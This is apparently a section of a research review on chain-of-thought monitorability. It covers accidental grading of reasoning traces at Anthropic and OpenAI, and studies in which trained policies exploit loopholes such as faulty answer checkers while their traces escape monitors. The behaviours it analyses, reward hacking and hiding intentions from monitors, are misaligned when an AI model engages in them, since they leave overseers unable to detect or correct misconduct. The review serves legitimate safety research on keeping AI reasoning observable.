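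The AI safety organization Redwood Research criticized Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for the trace). It lists two earlier cases. A separate error had exposed traces in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Traces had also been visible during the training of Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

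Redwood argues that reading the exact reward inputs for 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. If an error affects only 0.01% of episodes, the same check would include an affected episode about 1% of the time. A better test for rare errors is to change only the trace in many episodes and see whether the reward changes. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's safety claims did not depend much on traces, so protecting the traces had not been a top priority.

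That review praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later found that some of its own graders had also seen traces. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that an affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It gives the Claude figure as 8% for all three models.

OpenAI gave evidence that little harm had resulted. Showing graders the trace had no easily measured effect on their rewards. The models' monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can predict behavior, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also described experiments in which graders did put pressure on traces. All but one involved more affected samples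 than any released model had, and the pressure did not change the properties OpenAI examined.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had raised. The remaining concern comes from effects the measurements could miss.

Seeing the trace might have a small effect on many scores. Two graders that cannot see it might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, so the comparison could not rule out a 1% effect from seeing the trace. A weak effect can still add up in a very large run. If training used ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, 1% of the affected 1.5% is 1.5 billion tokens.

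The other possibility is a strong effect on rare traces. Suppose the policy mentions a misaligned goal in one of every thousand affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only for those, which would be 0.0015% of all rollouts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Such mentions could become rarer without changing the monitorability score. The reviewer puts the chance that something like this happened at about 3%. Even then, a monitor would probably catch harmful actions, but developers would have lost evidence about the model's goals.

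### Unrewarded traces can be uninformative too

Redwood's reviewer suspects that other causes may matter more than these accidents. OpenAI sometimes trains models on text from earlier models, whose traces may already be hard to monitor. Rewards for answers can also change traces, since the same policy writes both.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied the effect of a flawed outcome reward when nothing rewards the trace. They trained three models on three tasks. In one, the prompt set a word limit but the reward went to responses that exceeded it. In another, the policy had to compare two responses that people liked equally, and the reward favored the one written by Google's Gemini. In the third, programs earned the reward by passing some tests and failing others. They also trained a control version of each model with a correct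 reward.

The policies with flawed rewards produced the unwanted behavior 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that read their traces flagged only 18% of these cases. Leaving traces unrewarded is therefore not enough to make them informative.

The title's word "degrades" is harder to justify, because the untrained models and the controls rarely misbehaved in these ways, so there was no earlier detection rate to compare with the 18%. The behaviors were also simple, and a policy can write too many words without planning to. Misconduct that requires long planning may leave more evidence in the trace.

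### Rewards that could keep traces informative

A thinking reward is usually given for valid steps, a coherent argument or brevity. OpenAI tested a different kind of pressure, a penalty for any mention of misconduct. Training can improve a policy's algebra without making its reasoning reveal less about its intentions. Yan and Hewitt cite earlier work in which traces became harder to monitor when the reward for the trace conflicted with the reward for the output. The two rewards mostly agree on ordinary mathematics problems, where sound steps help produce right answers.

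The difference is smaller in practice than in principle, because a judge of general quality may give a low score to a trace that discusses how to exploit a faulty test, which penalizes the mention. Rewarding brevity is also risky. OpenAI found that models are easier to monitor when they think for longer, and warns that length limits encourage them to reason less. Some of the thinking rewards described earlier favor traces without hedging or repeated checks, which could also remove useful evidence.

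A developer can also reward a model for disclosing what influenced its answer. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a possible influence on the answer to each training prompt, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive. One of their three methods used language models' judgments of the traces and answers as the reward. The other two trained the policy with guidance from a copy of the model that had been told to describe the influence. All three generally made the influence easier for monitors to detect.

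How much easier is uncertain, because some of the answers would have been the same without the added text. Let p₁ be how often the behavior of interest occurs with the added text, and p₀ how often it occurs without it. Among the cases where the behavior occurs with the added text, let t be the share that the monitor flags. With R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, Fu and colleagues prove that the monitor's detection rate c for behavior that the added text really caused satisfies

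$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{t+R-1}{R}\right) \le c \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{t}{R}\right)$$

Suppose a hint raises the rate of a wrong answer from 40% to 80%, so the hint caused half of the wrong answers (R is 0.5), and the monitor flags half of the wrong answers. The monitor may have caught all of the answers that the hint caused or none of them, so the limits are 1 and 0. The standard measure uses the upper limit. In one of the tests, training raised the upper-limit score by 12.45 points and lowered the lower-limit score by 6.22. OpenAI's monitorability score also uses the upper limit for tests of this kind, which is another reason why monitorability could change while the score stays steady.

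### Tying the trace to the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from the fact that a trace can help a monitor predict an answer only if it contains information about that answer. They reward this directly. For a prompt x, the policy writes K traces z₁ to z_K, each with an answer. Before an adjustment for the answer's length and a cap, the extra reward for answer oᵢ is

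$$\log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

The first term measures the probability the policy assigns to an answer after the answer's own trace, and the second measures the average probability it assigns to the same answer across all the traces in the group. If the probability is 0.8 after the answer's own trace and 0.2 after each of three others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 after all four traces, the reward is zero, so confidence in the answer is not enough to produce a reward.

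The researchers tested the reward on tasks with deliberate loopholes, while a second reward encouraged traces that a monitor would not flag. In the mathematics task, for example, the answer checker accepted any negative number. The table gives percentages at the end of training. The last column is the accuracy a monitor would have if it never flagged anything, calculated from the rate of cheating.

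| Task | Tying reward | Monitor accuracy | Rate of cheating | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No | 6.4 | 96.9 | 3.1 |
| | Yes | 94.3 | 1.3 | 98.7 |
| Programming | No | 28.5 | 72.0 | 28.0 |
| | Yes | 88.9 | 11.9 | 88.1 |
| Formalizing theorems | No | 0.8 | 98.4 | 1.6 |
| | Yes | 51.2 | 25.8 | 74.2 |

Monitor accuracy rose greatly, but the last column shows that this was mostly because the policies cheated less. A monitor that flagged nothing would have gained almost as much accuracy or more. The tying reward clearly reduced cheating under these conditions, which is valuable in itself, but the accuracy figures do not establish that the monitor would catch the cheating that remained.

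Ratings by a separate language model give better evidence about the traces. The model scored how completely each trace explained the answer, from 0 to 4. With the tying reward, the average score rose from 1.7 to 2.6 in programming and from 1.0 to 2.5 in formalizing theorems, but barely changed in mathematics, where it was already 3.3.

The reward was much less effective on a fourth task, solving simple equations, where the policy scored higher if the monitor predicted that its answer would be wrong. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of the traces, although better instructions for the monitor almost fully restored its accuracy. Anwar and colleagues point out that, because the formula uses the policy's own probabilities, the reward favors traces that are informative to the policy but may not be informative to a monitor or a person.

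### The missing measurement

The results described earlier for SophiaVL-R1, Zhang and colleagues' gated reward, and Posterior-GRPO cover accuracy, trace length and the judged quality of traces. None of them measures how well a monitor can detect misconduct in the trained policy's traces, so it is unknown how much these methods weaken oversight, if at all.

Measuring how a reward for reasoning affects a monitor's ability to catch cheating would require tasks with a known loophole and two policies that start from the same model, one trained on the outcome reward alone and the other with the reasoning reward added. The test would compare the share of cheating that the monitor flags in each policy, along with its rate of false alarms. Overall accuracy would not be enough, because it can rise when a policy cheats less, even if the monitor is no better at catching cheating.
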